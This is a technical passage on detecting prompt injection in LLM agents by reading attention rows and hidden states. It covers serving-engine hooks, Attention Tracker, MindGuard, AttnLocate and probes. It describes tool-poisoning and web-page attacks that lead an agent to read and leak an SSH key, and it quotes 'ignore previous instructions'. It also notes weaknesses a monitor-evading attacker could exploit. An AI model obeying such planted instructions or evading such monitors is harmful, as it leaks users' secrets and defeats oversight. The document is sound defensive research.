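With 100,000 tokens and $d = 128$, $K^{\top}v$ has only 128 entries. Computing $Q(K^{\top}v)$ takes about 26 million steps, whereas building $S$ would take 1.28 trillion. Glassbox repeats these two multiplications with suitable vectors to estimate the largest singular values of $S$, which measure how strongly a few patterns dominate a head's scores.

This shortcut fails after the softmax, because the softmax exponentiates each score separately. Glassbox handles that case with its own fused kernel, which works like ordinary fused attention but with test vectors in place of $V$. The kernel therefore still computes every score but never stores the matrix.

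The kernel could also provide a measurement that the post doesn't list. If the test vector had a 1 for each token of a web page and a 0 everywhere else, the kernel would return each token's total attention to that page. A defender tracing a tool call might find this more useful than singular values.

Glassbox can also extract other features, such as how much each token attends to itself and how much attention each token receives. It cites Attention Tracker for one group of features, but those features describe the symmetry of the attention matrix, so they do not replace measuring the share of attention on the user's request.

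In normal use, Glassbox replaces vLLM's attention component with its own, which runs standard attention and then collects the queries. At set intervals, it also takes the keys from the cache and computes the features. The operator chooses the layers, heads and interval, and can send the results to a file or to a monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. The sample configuration computes singular values every 32 generated tokens. A short tool call may fit between two measurements, so a defender who wants to catch the SSH key would need a shorter interval or a measurement triggered by the start of a call.

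The post includes no overhead measurements, but the developers promise them for later. The example server command turns off CUDA graphs, which slows the server even before Glassbox computes anything. The developers were also considering a shadow mode that would run Glassbox alongside the serving path and add no delay to the response.

The demonstration uses OPT-125m, a very small model. In layer 1, the ratio between the two largest singular values stayed between about 12 and 14 throughout the run, which suggests a fixed pattern such as attention to the first token. In layer 3, the ratio fell from 12.2 to 5.33 as the text grew more varied. The demonstration shows that the plugin can extract different signals from different layers, but it does not test whether those signals can be used to detect an attack. The two datasets the post names for future evaluation, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, concern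 hallucination and truthfulness rather than attacks.

### Hidden states in vLLM

vLLM has had its own way to export hidden states since version 0.18.0. It reuses machinery for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the feature adds a dummy draft model, which receives these states and writes them into its own part of the KV cache. A connector, the component that normally moves cached keys and values between servers, then saves them to disk.

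The hidden states from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. That is too much to return in an ordinary response, so the caller receives a file path. Keeping the states in the cache also leaves less space for other requests. Each token needs about 147 kB for its keys and values, and four layers of hidden states add 33 kB, or 22%.

The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction saved hidden states only for prompt tokens and made the engine wait while it wrote to disk. According to *Hidden State Extraction* in vLLM's June 2026 documentation, callers can now also request the hidden states of generated tokens, and the engine writes them in the background. An operator can let callers choose the file path, but should do this only for trusted callers, because they can then write anywhere on the server.

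The most serious restriction for agents is that the operator has to disable chunked prefill to use the extraction feature. Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces so that other requests can progress in between. Without it, one agent with a very long new input could delay all other requests on that engine.

IBM recommends its own plugin for monitors that need only the last token's state. In the benchmark summary in IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the time to extract that state doesn't grow with the prompt, while vLLM's own method takes memory from the KV cache. The two methods give numerically equivalent states when they extract all tokens. A probe on the last token of Qwen3-8B would need about 33 kB of data from four layers, so exporting the states for the whole prompt would be wasteful.

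On Qwen3-4B, DMI's developers counted about 438 captures per forward pass and 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's feature collects. The data include queries and keys, from which an analyst could later compute attention rows.

A maintainer closed an older feature request by Liu (2025) in March 2026 because the new feature covered the same need. A separate proposal for observation plugins would let a monitor read internal values and tell vLLM to continue or abort a request. It was still only a proposal when the Glassbox developers wrote their post, but they were building a prototype on top of it. Until vLLM has a feature like this, a monitor can raise an alarm from a plugin, but the agent's own software has to stop the tool call.

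### Hidden states in SGLang

SGLang, another widely used open-source engine, also gives access to hidden states. SGLang's *Model Hooks* describes how an operator can use the server's settings to attach hooks to chosen parts of a model. The hooks run on every forward pass and can export hidden states to other software. A separate setting returns hidden states with the response.

CUDA graphs also interfere with collecting internal data in SGLang. Operators must disable them before collecting data with msProbe, a diagnostic tool, according to MindStudio's *Precision Data Collection in SGLang*. SGLang also lets people who edit the model code mark a single function to run outside the graph, while the rest of the model keeps the speed benefit.

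The attention code varies more. SGLang lists 22 attention backends and lets an operator choose different ones for prefill and decoding. A monitor that modifies only one backend may therefore cover the processing of a web page during prefill but miss the generation of a tool call during decoding, or the reverse.

A serving engine can return hidden states with the wrong request. In a 2025 SGLang bug report, a user described the engine attaching prompt states to the wrong outputs when it processed requests in batches, but not when it processed them one at a time. A monitor using these mismatched states could flag one user's session for an attack in another user's session. Tests with single requests would miss this fault, so operators should send a batch of distinct prompts and compare each result with the same prompt run alone.

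### Replaying a finished request

An operator can also leave the serving engine unchanged, save only the token IDs, and replay them through a second copy of the model. A customer of a managed endpoint can do the same. A reply to ManikandanB in *Is there a hook/flag to capture activation statistics during inference* suggests this method for calibrating a compressed model, and it also works for monitoring.

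The replay can process the prompt and the finished tool call in a single prefill pass because all the tokens are known. It needs hardware for a second copy of the model, and if that copy's cache is empty, it has to process the entire context again. An operator who wants to block calls this way can replay only the high-risk steps and hold each call until its replay finishes.

The second copy should run on the same engine where possible. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small differences between vLLM and Transformers, a library common in research, can cause bugs in software that relies on hidden states. vLLM can export the last layer's output, but without the final normalisation that Transformers usually applies to it. A probe trained on output from one would receive vectors of a very different scale if it were run on output from the other.

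### What complicates reading

**Several GPUs.** Operators usually split a large model so that each GPU computes some of the attention heads. A monitor then has to collect rows from every GPU and match them to the right heads. vLLM Hook's worker does this by working out which part of the model each GPU holds. vLLM's own extraction feature supports several GPUs in one machine. Some operators also run prefill and decoding on different servers. A monitor must then run on the prefill server to read the prompt's hidden states and on the decoding server to read the tool call. If the two servers divide the model differently, SGLang has to cut up and reassemble cached data, as LMSYS (2026) describes for Qwen3.8.

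**Reused prefixes.** Hidden states are missing for cached tokens, and software can mishandle the gap. Dutch-voyage (2025) proposed a correction for SGLang in *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect*. Another user then reported that repeating the same request still returned a single row of prompt states instead of one per token. A monitor that averages hidden states over the prompt would give the repeated request a different score.

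vLLM's feature avoids this by caching the hidden states alongside the keys and values. Not every related project does the same. vLLM's *RFC* (2026), a request from February for workflows that pass hidden states in or out, describes prefix caching as effectively unavailable in those cases. Another remedy is the separate store in LMCache's *Hidden states*, which keeps them in the computer's ordinary memory. It is off by default, and the software that runs the model has to write to it.

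A monitor that computes attention rows has to read the keys for earlier tokens from the cache, as Glassbox does. The simplified code for vLLM Hook copies queries and keys as they enter the attention component, so it may not capture keys from a reused prefix. An operator can test this by sending the same poisoned context twice and checking whether the scores agree.

**Speculative decoding.** The large model computes internal values for all the tokens that the draft model proposes, including those the large model then rejects. A monitor that doesn't discard the values for rejected tokens will score text that never appeared in the output. vLLM's extraction feature also occupies the setting that normally selects a speculative method, so an operator who turns it on probably gives up speculative decoding on that engine. Schmitt-Ulms puts the speedup from speculative decoding at up to two to five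 times, depending on the method. For some operators, losing that speedup would outweigh every other drawback of extraction.

**Reduced precision.** Many operators store weights or cached keys in 8 or 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes the hidden states, and the softmax can magnify an error in an attention score. An error of 0.1 changes the corresponding exponential by about 10%. Attention may still be highest on the same passage, but a threshold set at full precision may give a different false alarm rate. It is safest to collect the monitor's training data and set its threshold on the exact version of the model that will serve users.

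### Layers without an attention matrix

Some recent models have layers for which no change to the attention code would help, because the layers don't compute softmax attention at all. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers, and only ten of them (numbers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39) have full attention. The other 30 use gated DeltaNet, or GDN, which carries information forward in a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size:

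$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Again, $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are a query, key and value. $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old content fades, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the new token overwrites it. The output $o_t$ depends on the accumulated matrix $S_t$. By the time the model writes the path of the SSH key, the planted instruction and the user's request are mixed together in $S_t$, and no row of weights separates them. An analyst could in principle work backwards through the updates to estimate each token's contribution. These estimates could be negative and would not add up to 1, so a detector built for attention weights could not use them as they are.

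Gupta and Tembey dealt with this by reading attention only in Qwen's ten full-attention layers. They selected heads whose attention shifts away from the user's request under attack, keeping 19 in Qwen and 12 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, where they had 30 attention layers to choose from. Attention Tracker still reached an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen for attacks that succeeded, so the ten layers were enough for detection in that test. However, the prompts had a single task and a single piece of outside content. In a long agent session, information could also pass through the GDN layers on its way to the tool call, and a monitor that reads only attention would miss that part of its path.

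Hidden states are available at every layer, including layers that have no attention matrix. Gupta and Tembey trained three single-layer probes on Qwen's hidden states, at layers 18, 20 and 24. If the paper numbers layers the same way throughout, none of these layers has an attention matrix.

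## Tracing a tool call back through attention

Three published methods help an operator use attention rows to judge a tool call. Attention Tracker measures whether the model is still attending to its instructions. MindGuard estimates which item in the context influenced the call. AttnLocate looks for the exact words that influenced it, then checks whether their source was authorized to direct the agent.

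### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) studied the last token of the input, which most directly influences what the model writes next. When the data that came with an instruction were harmless, some heads in Llama-3-8B gave much of this token's attention to the instruction. When the data contained a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" and a new task, those heads attended to the new task instead. This shift, which Hung and colleagues call the distraction effect, was larger for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

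To measure it, they add up the attention weights $\alpha_i$ that the last token gives to the tokens of the instruction $I$, separately for each head $h$ in each layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}$$

Most heads don't show the effect, so the method has to find those that do. GPT-4 wrote 30 random sentences to serve as harmless data for a trivial instruction to say a certain word. The researchers turned each sentence into an attack by adding an order to ignore the instruction and say something else. They keep a head if

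$$\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\,\sigma_A$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction, on normal data ($N$) and attacks ($A$), and $k$ is 4. Suppose a head averages 0.60 on normal data with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacks with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two sides are 0.48 and 0.40, so the head stays. If the standard deviation on normal data were 0.06, the left side would fall to 0.36 and the head would drop out.

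In Llama-3-8B, only about three heads (0.3%) pass. The focus score is the average of $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$ over these heads, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. With these heads, the AUROC was 0.986 on deepset, a public collection of short prompt injections. It was 0.821 with all heads and 0.869 when a stricter rule left about one. Across five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker reached 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset and 0.99 to 1.00 on a second collection, Open-Prompt-Injection. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier from Meta, scored 0.75 and 0.97 on the same two collections.

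Hung and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but Kawasaki and Lee point out that it needs labelled examples to choose the heads. They also found that the public code computes a different score from the one in Hung and colleagues' paper. The code divides the attention on the instruction by the attention on the instruction and data together, so it ignores attention that goes to sinks elsewhere in the context. If the instruction gets 0.2 of the attention, the data 0.2 and a sink at the start 0.6, the paper's score is 0.2 and the code's is 0.5. An operator who implements one score can't reuse a threshold set for the other.

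A low focus score indicates that the model's attention has shifted away from the user's request, but not what it shifted to. In the SSH case, the operator could not tell from the score whether the cause was a web page or a tool description. The score is also computed just before the model starts writing, so it is not tied to any particular tool call.

### MindGuard

MindGuard, which Wang and colleagues designed to counter tool poisoning, works backwards from the finished call. It divides the context into the user's request, each tool's description and each earlier tool result, and finds the token positions of each by matching text. It also divides the call into two targets: everything up to and including the tool's name, and the argument values.

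A model often copies an argument such as a file path straight from the context, which produces strong, concentrated attention, while its choice of tool produces a fainter, more scattered pattern. Treating the tool choice and the arguments as a single target reduced average precision by 7% on Qwen3-8B. Separating them is useful in the SSH case because the user also wanted ReadFile, so the choice of tool could look normal while the path did not.

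MindGuard then combines the attention of all layers, with most weight on the middle ones, and removes attention sinks. It picks out the 80 input tokens that receive the most attention in total and checks how evenly that attention is spread over the $N$ output tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j \log P_j$$

$P_j$ is the share of the token's received attention that comes from output token $j$. An even spread gives $H = 1$, and MindGuard treats a token above 0.85 as a sink and sets its attention to zero. Suppose a call has four tokens, and the first token of the context receives attention of about 0.40 from each. Its $H$ is almost 1, so MindGuard filters it out. A token in the planted instruction that receives 0.02, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.06 has an $H$ of about 0.44, so MindGuard keeps it. When sinks were not filtered at all, average precision on Qwen3-8B dropped by 36%.

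Long items cause another problem, since hundreds of tiny weights can add up to a large total. MindGuard therefore squares each attention weight $A_{ij}$ before adding them up for a source $s$ and a target $t$:

$$w(s,t) = \sum_{i \in t}\sum_{j \in s} A_{ij}^2$$

A single attention weight of 0.30 on a planted path equals the sum of 300 weights of 0.001 on a long, harmless description. Squaring the weights before summing them gives 0.09 for the path and 0.0003 for the description.

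After scaling these totals to a common range, MindGuard computes a ratio for every tool that the agent did not call:

$$\alpha_{s,t} = \frac{w(s,t)}{w(u,t) + w(c,t)}$$

Here $s$ is the uninvoked tool's description, $u$ is the user's request and $c$ is the invoked tool's description. Servers that differ in the number and length of their tool descriptions are easier to compare by this ratio than by the raw weights.

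Suppose the instruction about the SSH key is in the description of a formatting tool that the agent never calls. The following weights, which are invented, show the influence on the path argument:

| Item in the context | Weight |
|---|---|
| Description of the formatting tool (suspect) | 0.30 |
| User's request | 0.25 |
| Description of ReadFile (invoked) | 0.35 |
| Everything else | 0.10 |

The ratio is 0.30 / (0.25 + 0.35) = 0.5. MindGuard raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds the threshold, so it would stop this call at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Wang and colleagues report what different thresholds cost on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, with its reasoning turned on:

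| Threshold | Attacks flagged | False alarms, poisoned description present | False alarms, clean context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 30.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 91.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 87.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Two subtle attacks in the paper's appendix fall in the lower part of this range. One description told the model to delete an email permanently before marking it as read, and the ratio was 0.51. The other told it to add 25 to the longitude of a driving destination, and the ratio was 0.38. An operator would have to accept false alarms on between 2% and 8% of clean calls to catch the longitude attack. The model had to calculate the new longitude, so it had no finished value to copy. The path of an SSH key can be copied letter by letter, so it should leave a clearer trace.

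The ratio only tests descriptions of uninvoked tools. MindGuard's graph of influences includes earlier tool results, but the ratio does not, so it would not flag a web page's instruction about the SSH key. It also misses an instruction in the invoked tool's own description, which adds to the denominator and makes the call look more normal. In the attack by Invariant Labs, the poisoned adding tool first made the agent read the key, and MindGuard could trace that call. The agent then passed the key to the adding tool, and the ratio would not flag that second call. Wang and colleagues leave such calls to ordinary permission checks, which would have to detect that a tool for adding numbers was receiving a long piece of text.

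### MindGuard's results

The test set, MCPTox, is a benchmark of tool poisoning based on real MCP servers. Wang and colleagues placed each malicious tool at a random position among the legitimate ones and kept the calls that carried out either the attack or the user's request. Because every MCPTox context contains a poisoned description, they also took harmless calls from ToolACE, a dataset for training models to call tools.

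The main measure is average precision, which is the share of alarms that are real attacks, averaged over all thresholds. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the share of attacks in the data. The table's second column gives that share for MCPTox.

| Model | Share of attacks in MCPTox calls | Average precision, MCPTox alone | Average precision, clean negatives | Correct source named |
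|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 93.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 32% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8% | 87.1% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 37% | 92.9% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4, thinking | 77% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 13% | 81.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18% | 94.7% | 99.2% | 100% |

The 94% to 99% range in the paper's abstract applies only to clean negatives. On MCPTox alone, the range is 82% to 98%. Phi-4's 96.8% is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would give 77% and its AUROC of 0.908 is the lowest of the seven. The last column counts only attacks MindGuard had already caught.

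Clean contexts are more realistic for most organisations, but the ones tested were short. Wang and colleagues used only the first turn of each ToolACE conversation, before any tool had returned a result. The false-alarm rates therefore don't cover an agent on its twentieth step, when the context is full of tool results and the model may draw on several of them. Registering more tools did not reduce performance, and the analysis added less than 5% to the running time, or under a second, on one A100 GPU.

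### AttnLocate

MindGuard blames a whole description, even if only one sentence in it is malicious. AttnLocate tries to find the sentence. Like MindGuard, it combines attention across heads and layers, but it gives most weight to layers about two-thirds of the way up:

$$w_l \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \tfrac{2}{3}L$$

In a model with $L = 36$ layers, the peak is at layer 24. Gao and colleagues give the width $\sigma$ as 2 in their design description and as $L/6$, here 6, in their experimental settings. With a width of 6, layer 12 gets about 14% as much weight as layer 24, while with a width of 2 it gets almost none. Anyone who rebuilds the system should try both widths.

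AttnLocate uses only the attention from the tool call to the outside content. For each token of that content, it computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the attention from the call's tokens, and a weighted average with learned weights. The maximum is high for a word that was copied into a single token of the call, while the mean is high for a word that influenced the whole call.

The next stage adapts a method for finding objects in images. A U-Net, a network originally used to outline shapes in medical images, repeatedly halves the length of the sequence to relate distant passages, then restores it to full length to find exact boundaries. At each position, the detector estimates whether the token belongs to an instruction that guided the call and how far that instruction extends to the left and right. A separate output estimates whether any such instruction exists. If that estimate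 is too low, AttnLocate returns nothing. Otherwise, it returns the single best span, so it would recover at most part of an instruction that an attacker split between two web pages.

Gao and colleagues train the detector to ignore attention sinks instead of deleting them. In training, background tokens count three times as much if they receive more than ten times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. On Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, this weighting cut the share of harmless calls flagged from 41.7% to 5.6%, while the share of attacks caught fell from 94.6% to 92.7%.

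Instructions from outside can be legitimate, so a separate step looks up who supplied the span the detector returns. The operator's policy assigns an authority level to each source, and each call has a minimum level. Suppose the user has level 3, tool descriptions 2 and web pages 1, and reading a file in ~/.ssh requires 3. AttnLocate flags the call if the span came from a web page, but allows it if the span is the user's request for the file.

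### AttnLocate's results

Gao and colleagues tested AttnLocate on MCPTox and on InjecAgent, a benchmark whose attacks are in the text that tools return. They trained 16 detectors, one for each combination of model and dataset. The detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.956 and a true-positive rate of 0.934 at a false-positive rate of 0.067. The overlap between the predicted and true spans, divided by the total number of tokens the two cover together, averaged 0.743. A detector would score about that if it placed a 20-token instruction three tokens too far to the right.

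At a false-positive rate of 0.067, the monitor flags about one harmless call in fifteen. If the errors were independent, a harmless session of 20 calls would have a 75% chance of at least one alarm. The false-positive rate may be lower in contexts without planted text, as it was for MindGuard.

On the same task, MindGuard did worse than in its own paper:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4, thinking |
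|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLocate: attacks flagged / false alarms | 92.7% / 5.6% | 91.0% / 5.9% | 94.7% / 7.0% |
| MindGuard: attacks flagged / false alarms | 81.3% / 11.7% | 80.7% / 9.4% | 74.7% / 15.1% |

In its own paper, MindGuard caught 91.9% of attacks on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode at a threshold of 0.7, with 1.2% false alarms. The difference between the two papers' figures for MindGuard is unlikely to come from researchers handicapping a rival, since the papers share several authors, including MindGuard's first author. The comparison still favours AttnLocate, because it was trained on examples from the benchmark and MindGuard has no trained detector. The difference is large enough that a defender should not rely on either set of figures without a local test. Some of the same researchers also built MCPTox, so the tool-poisoning results still need an independent check.

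AttnLocate caught fewer attacks as the context grew, from 97.2% in contexts of up to 256 tokens to 85.7% in those above 2,048. False alarms also fell, from 7.1% to 1.6%, so a lower threshold for long contexts might recover some of the missed attacks. The recorded agent sessions described earlier had median histories of 70,000 to 131,000 tokens, far longer than 2,048, and we can't tell from these tests how many attacks AttnLocate would catch in histories that long.

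Gao and colleagues also trained a detector on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and used it on other models without retraining. This works because AttnLocate averages over heads and layers, so its features have the same form for every model. The AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.921 on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and to 0.859 on Phi-4. It fell to 0.867 on Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. An operator who changes a model's reasoning setting should therefore retest the detector as if the model were new.

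### Deciding who may direct the agent

AttnLocate's results changed little between three authority policies. When only the system prompt and the user had authority, it caught 94.9% of attacks with 8.6% false alarms. Allowing tool directives as well gave 92.7% and 5.6%, and allowing tool results gave 90.9% and 4.8%. It is not clear what the wider policies permit. In MCPTox the attacks are directives in tool descriptions, so a policy that authorised all such directives would have authorised the attacks. Presumably the wider policies authorise only some of them, such as those in the description of the tool the agent calls.

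A harder problem is that users often want the agent to follow outside text. In a survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues (not the MindGuard group) cite agents that follow configuration files or choose their next step based on what they find. If a user asks an agent to install a program as its README file describes, the README should guide the calls. MindGuard treats only the user's request and the invoked tool's description as legitimate influences on a call. If an operator extended its ratio to tool results, ordinary work like this would look suspicious. AttnLocate could allow it, but the operator would have to raise the authority of this README for this request, and not of every file the agent opens.

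The survey found that most benchmarks leave out such tasks. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of InjecAgent and AgentDojo, whose harmless tool results contain no instructions. Its example of a harmless instruction is a grammar checker telling a writing agent to simplify its sentences. A detector that flags every instruction could do well on these benchmarks but would block the grammar checker in practice.

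AlignSentinel trains a classifier with three classes: text with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, text with an instruction that serves it, and text with no instruction. The classifier's input is the attention from the tool result to the user's request. In Jia and colleagues' example, tokens in a conflicting instruction attended less to the request than tokens in the other two kinds of text did. The three-class version also detected conflicting instructions better than one trained only to separate them from all other text. AlignSentinel checks whether an instruction fits the task, while AttnLocate's authority check looks at where it came from. A README on an attacker's website could pass AlignSentinel's check if it included an instruction that sounded like part of the installation, so a defender has reason to use both.

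### Attention in longer agent tasks

In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in realistic data such as bank records and workplace messages. They took the step at which the agent reads the planted text, and treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data. They also built AttnDA, which replaces the simple average over a few heads with a weighted sum over all of them. Apart from a small correction for stability, each head's weight is

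$$w_{l,h} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the head's focus score on attacks and normal data. A head counts for more if its focus changes a lot under attack and varies little otherwise.

The table shows the average AUROC over five models. LLMail-Inject contains emails written for a competition to attack an email assistant. Kawasaki and Lee paired these emails with cleaned copies.

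| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | AttnDA, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, trained on the same set | AttnDA, trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker performed close to chance on AgentDojo when its attention heads were chosen using synthetic sentences. On Qwen2-1.5B it scored 0.39, which means it tended to rate attacks as more normal than harmless data. Choosing the heads on AgentDojo itself hardly helped. AttnDA reached 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo, but at best 0.65 when trained on one of the other datasets.

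The length of the tool results partly explains this. On deepset, harmless inputs had clearly higher focus scores than attacks, but on AgentDojo, where the inputs were much longer, the two groups' scores largely overlapped. A long bank record may draw attention away from the user's task even if it contains no attack. Hung and colleagues had concluded that length hardly matters, but they tested this by extending the data for a single instruction and had not tried structured tool output.

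Some heads also respond in the opposite direction. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the user's task a larger share of attention when AgentDojo data contained an attack. Such heads had 27.1% of the total squared weight on AgentDojo, but only 1.3% on deepset. Attention Tracker's selection rule keeps only heads whose focus drops, so it discards these heads. Kawasaki and Lee also compared the weights AttnDA learned from each dataset, using a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The weights from AgentDojo scored 0.06 to 0.17 against those from the other datasets, compared with 0.80 between two random resamples of AgentDojo. The useful heads seem to differ between short prompts and agent data.

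MindGuard and AttnLocate combine all heads before they look for a signal. Wang and colleagues argue that a selection of heads has to be redone after every fine-tuning, and that an attack could work through the heads left out. But if some heads attend more to a passage during an attack and others attend less, averaging them could cancel much of the signal. Both systems may be less affected because they read attention from the finished call instead of the last input token. Nobody has published a test of either on AgentDojo.

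AttnLocate's detectors were trained on InjecAgent, so their good results there do not show that they would work on other types of data. Attention Tracker also reached 0.95 on InjecAgent when its attention heads were selected using that data. AttnLocate's transfer test changed the model but used only MCPTox, so it did not test a change in the type of data, which is where AttnDA failed.

The AgentDojo results come from only 51 cases, 25 from banking and 26 from workplace chat, because Kawasaki and Lee had limited GPU memory. They had to divide these cases between training and testing. The 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00 and does not include the uncertainty from training on so few cases. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the analysis of individual heads covers only Qwen2-1.5B. The study also appears to count every planted instruction as an attack,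 including any that the model did not follow, and those may shift its attention less. Still, the fall from 0.97 to 0.57 is too large to dismiss, especially for a method whose main attraction was that it would work anywhere. An enterprise that wants an attention-based monitor will probably need to collect examples from its own agent.

### Does attention show influence?

All these methods assume that text which receives a lot of attention from a tool call strongly influenced the call. This assumption can fail in two ways. An attention weight only scales a token's value vector, which may itself be small. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. By the upper layers, a token's hidden state also contains information from other tokens, so attention to the full stop after a planted sentence may retrieve information from the sentence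 itself.

Researchers have argued about whether attention explains a model's output since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. Wang and colleagues cite it for the finding that someone can manipulate a single head without changing the model's output. They reply that attention combined over many heads and layers is more stable, and that a monitor needs only a reliable correlation. They acknowledge that their argument is not a proof and offers no guarantee against an attacker who tries to keep attention low.

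The reply is reasonable for detection, and MindGuard's results on MCPTox support it better than a simple test for malicious text could. The detector had to separate calls that followed a poisoned description from calls that ignored one. It did so with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, so attention tracked whether the model followed the description.

A correlation is weaker support for attribution. If MindGuard identifies a tool as the source of a call, an operator may disconnect that tool or accuse its supplier. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the instruction. In a real incident, two passages might both receive attention even though only one changed the call. The direct test is to remove a passage and rerun the step, as AttriGuard and AgentSentry do. An operator could use attention to pick one or two suspect passages and test only those, which would take far fewer runs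 than testing every item in the context.

Planted text can influence a tool call indirectly, through the model's reasoning. In the SSH case, the model might read the web page, write in its reasoning that it has to check the key first, and then copy the path from that sentence. The call would attend mainly to the reasoning. AttnLocate excludes reasoning tokens and measures only attention from the final call to outside content. MindGuard also uses only the final call, so either method could find little attention on the page that the instruction came from.

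Reasoning before the tool call caused no obvious failure in either method's tests. MindGuard's AUROC on Qwen3-8B was 0.991 without thinking and 0.987 with it, and AttnLocate's rose from 0.949 to 0.988. The models apparently still attended to the planted text when they generated the call. They may attend to it less after thousands of tokens of reasoning, or when the reasoning already contains the complete path.

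A defender could trace the call back to the web page in two steps, through the model's reasoning. If the call gives 0.5 of its attention to a sentence of reasoning, and that sentence gave 0.4 of its attention to the web page, the indirect share is roughly 0.2. This requires attention rows for the reasoning as well as the call, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning would add 2,000 rows per head. Neither paper tests this method. Wang and colleagues tried attention rollout, a related technique that multiplies attention from layer to layer, and found that it tended to hide the signs of an attack.

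The same gap exists between steps. An agent that writes the planted instruction into a plan will attend to that plan later, but any record of sources would attribute the plan to the agent itself. Wang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work.

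## Training a probe on hidden states

A probe on hidden states needs far less data than a monitor that traces attention back from a finished tool call, and it can act before the model has written the call. The probe computes a score from the model's hidden-state vector for one token, or from a summary of several vectors. The classifier is simple, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing the training examples and the vectors to read.

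### From labelled runs to a threshold

The operator first runs the model on harmless inputs and on attacks, saves the hidden states and labels each run. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups, including accidental differences in how the groups were built. If planted text makes the attacked documents longer, for instance, a probe can do well by measuring length. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, therefore included longer test documents of several paragraphs and put the planted text at the beginning, middle and end equally often.

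Most designs read the hidden state of the last input token, because it is the only input token that can draw on the whole context. In a chat model, this token is usually part of the fixed formatting that opens the model's turn, so it is the same in every run and differences in its hidden state come from the context. It is also added again at every step, so the engine computes its hidden state even when the rest of the context is cached.

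A probe's performance also depends on which layer the hidden state comes from. Near the bottom of the model, the hidden state reflects little more than the token itself, and near the top it is specialised for predicting the next token. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests on Llama-3 70B, the AUROC was 0.67 at layer 0, 0.99 at layer 15 and 0.93 at the last layer, 79. On Mistral 7B, no layer did better than the last, so comparing layers on held-out data is better than following a fixed rule.

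To read more than one token, an operator has to pool the tokens' vectors into a single vector of fixed size. An average is stable, but 20 planted tokens contribute only 1% of the average over a 2,000-token page. Taking the maximum of each entry across tokens preserves a short, strong signal, although a long page has more chances to produce a high value by accident.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies the hidden state $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

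$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with (1.5, 0.2) for an attack and (0.3, 0.8) for a harmless page. Training starts with all weights at zero, so both score 0.5. Each step multiplies each example's vector by its error, which is the label (1 for the attack, 0 for the harmless page) minus the score, and adds the result to the weights. The first step adds 0.5 × (1.5, 0.2) for the attack and subtracts 0.5 × (0.3, 0.8) for the harmless page, which gives $w$ = (0.60, −0.30). The constant $b$ changes by the sum of the errors, which is zero in this step. The attack now scores 0.70 and the harmless page 0.49. A second step gives $w$ = (0.91, −0.63) and $b$ = −0.18, with scores of 0.74 and 0.40.

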